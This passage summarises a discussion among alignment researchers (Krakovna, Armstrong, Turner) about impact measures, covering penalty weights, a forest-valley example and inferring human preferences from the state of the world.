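Krakovna answered that talk of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point, which was that a measure with no information about human preferences can't distinguish a bucket that someone treasures from one that nobody wants, so it may give both the same penalty. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent, but said there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needs to do.

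She suggested handling the bucket with weights. A low overall weight on the penalty would let the robot kick the bucket if it had to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, and weights on states or auxiliary goals could reflect how much people value what is in the bucket. In the six-state valley, putting all the weight on the two original states would raise the penalty for clearing from 0.33 to 1, even with a perfect archive. But weights can only separate states that the description already distinguishes, so they can't favor original forest over regrown forest if the description treats both as the same state.

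Krakovna thinks people needn't supply all these weights, because an agent can infer some preferences from the state it finds the world in. An unbroken vase on a table suggests that someone has taken care not to break it. The inference is weaker for a wild valley, which may still be forested because someone protected it or because nobody has yet bothered to clear it.

Armstrong agreed with her that an impact measure doesn't need a complete account of human values, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a low impact. They would probably agree that clearing the valley is a large change, but they would not agree on whether a restored valley is the same as an untouched one. The credit for a working archive depends on judging the two to be the same.
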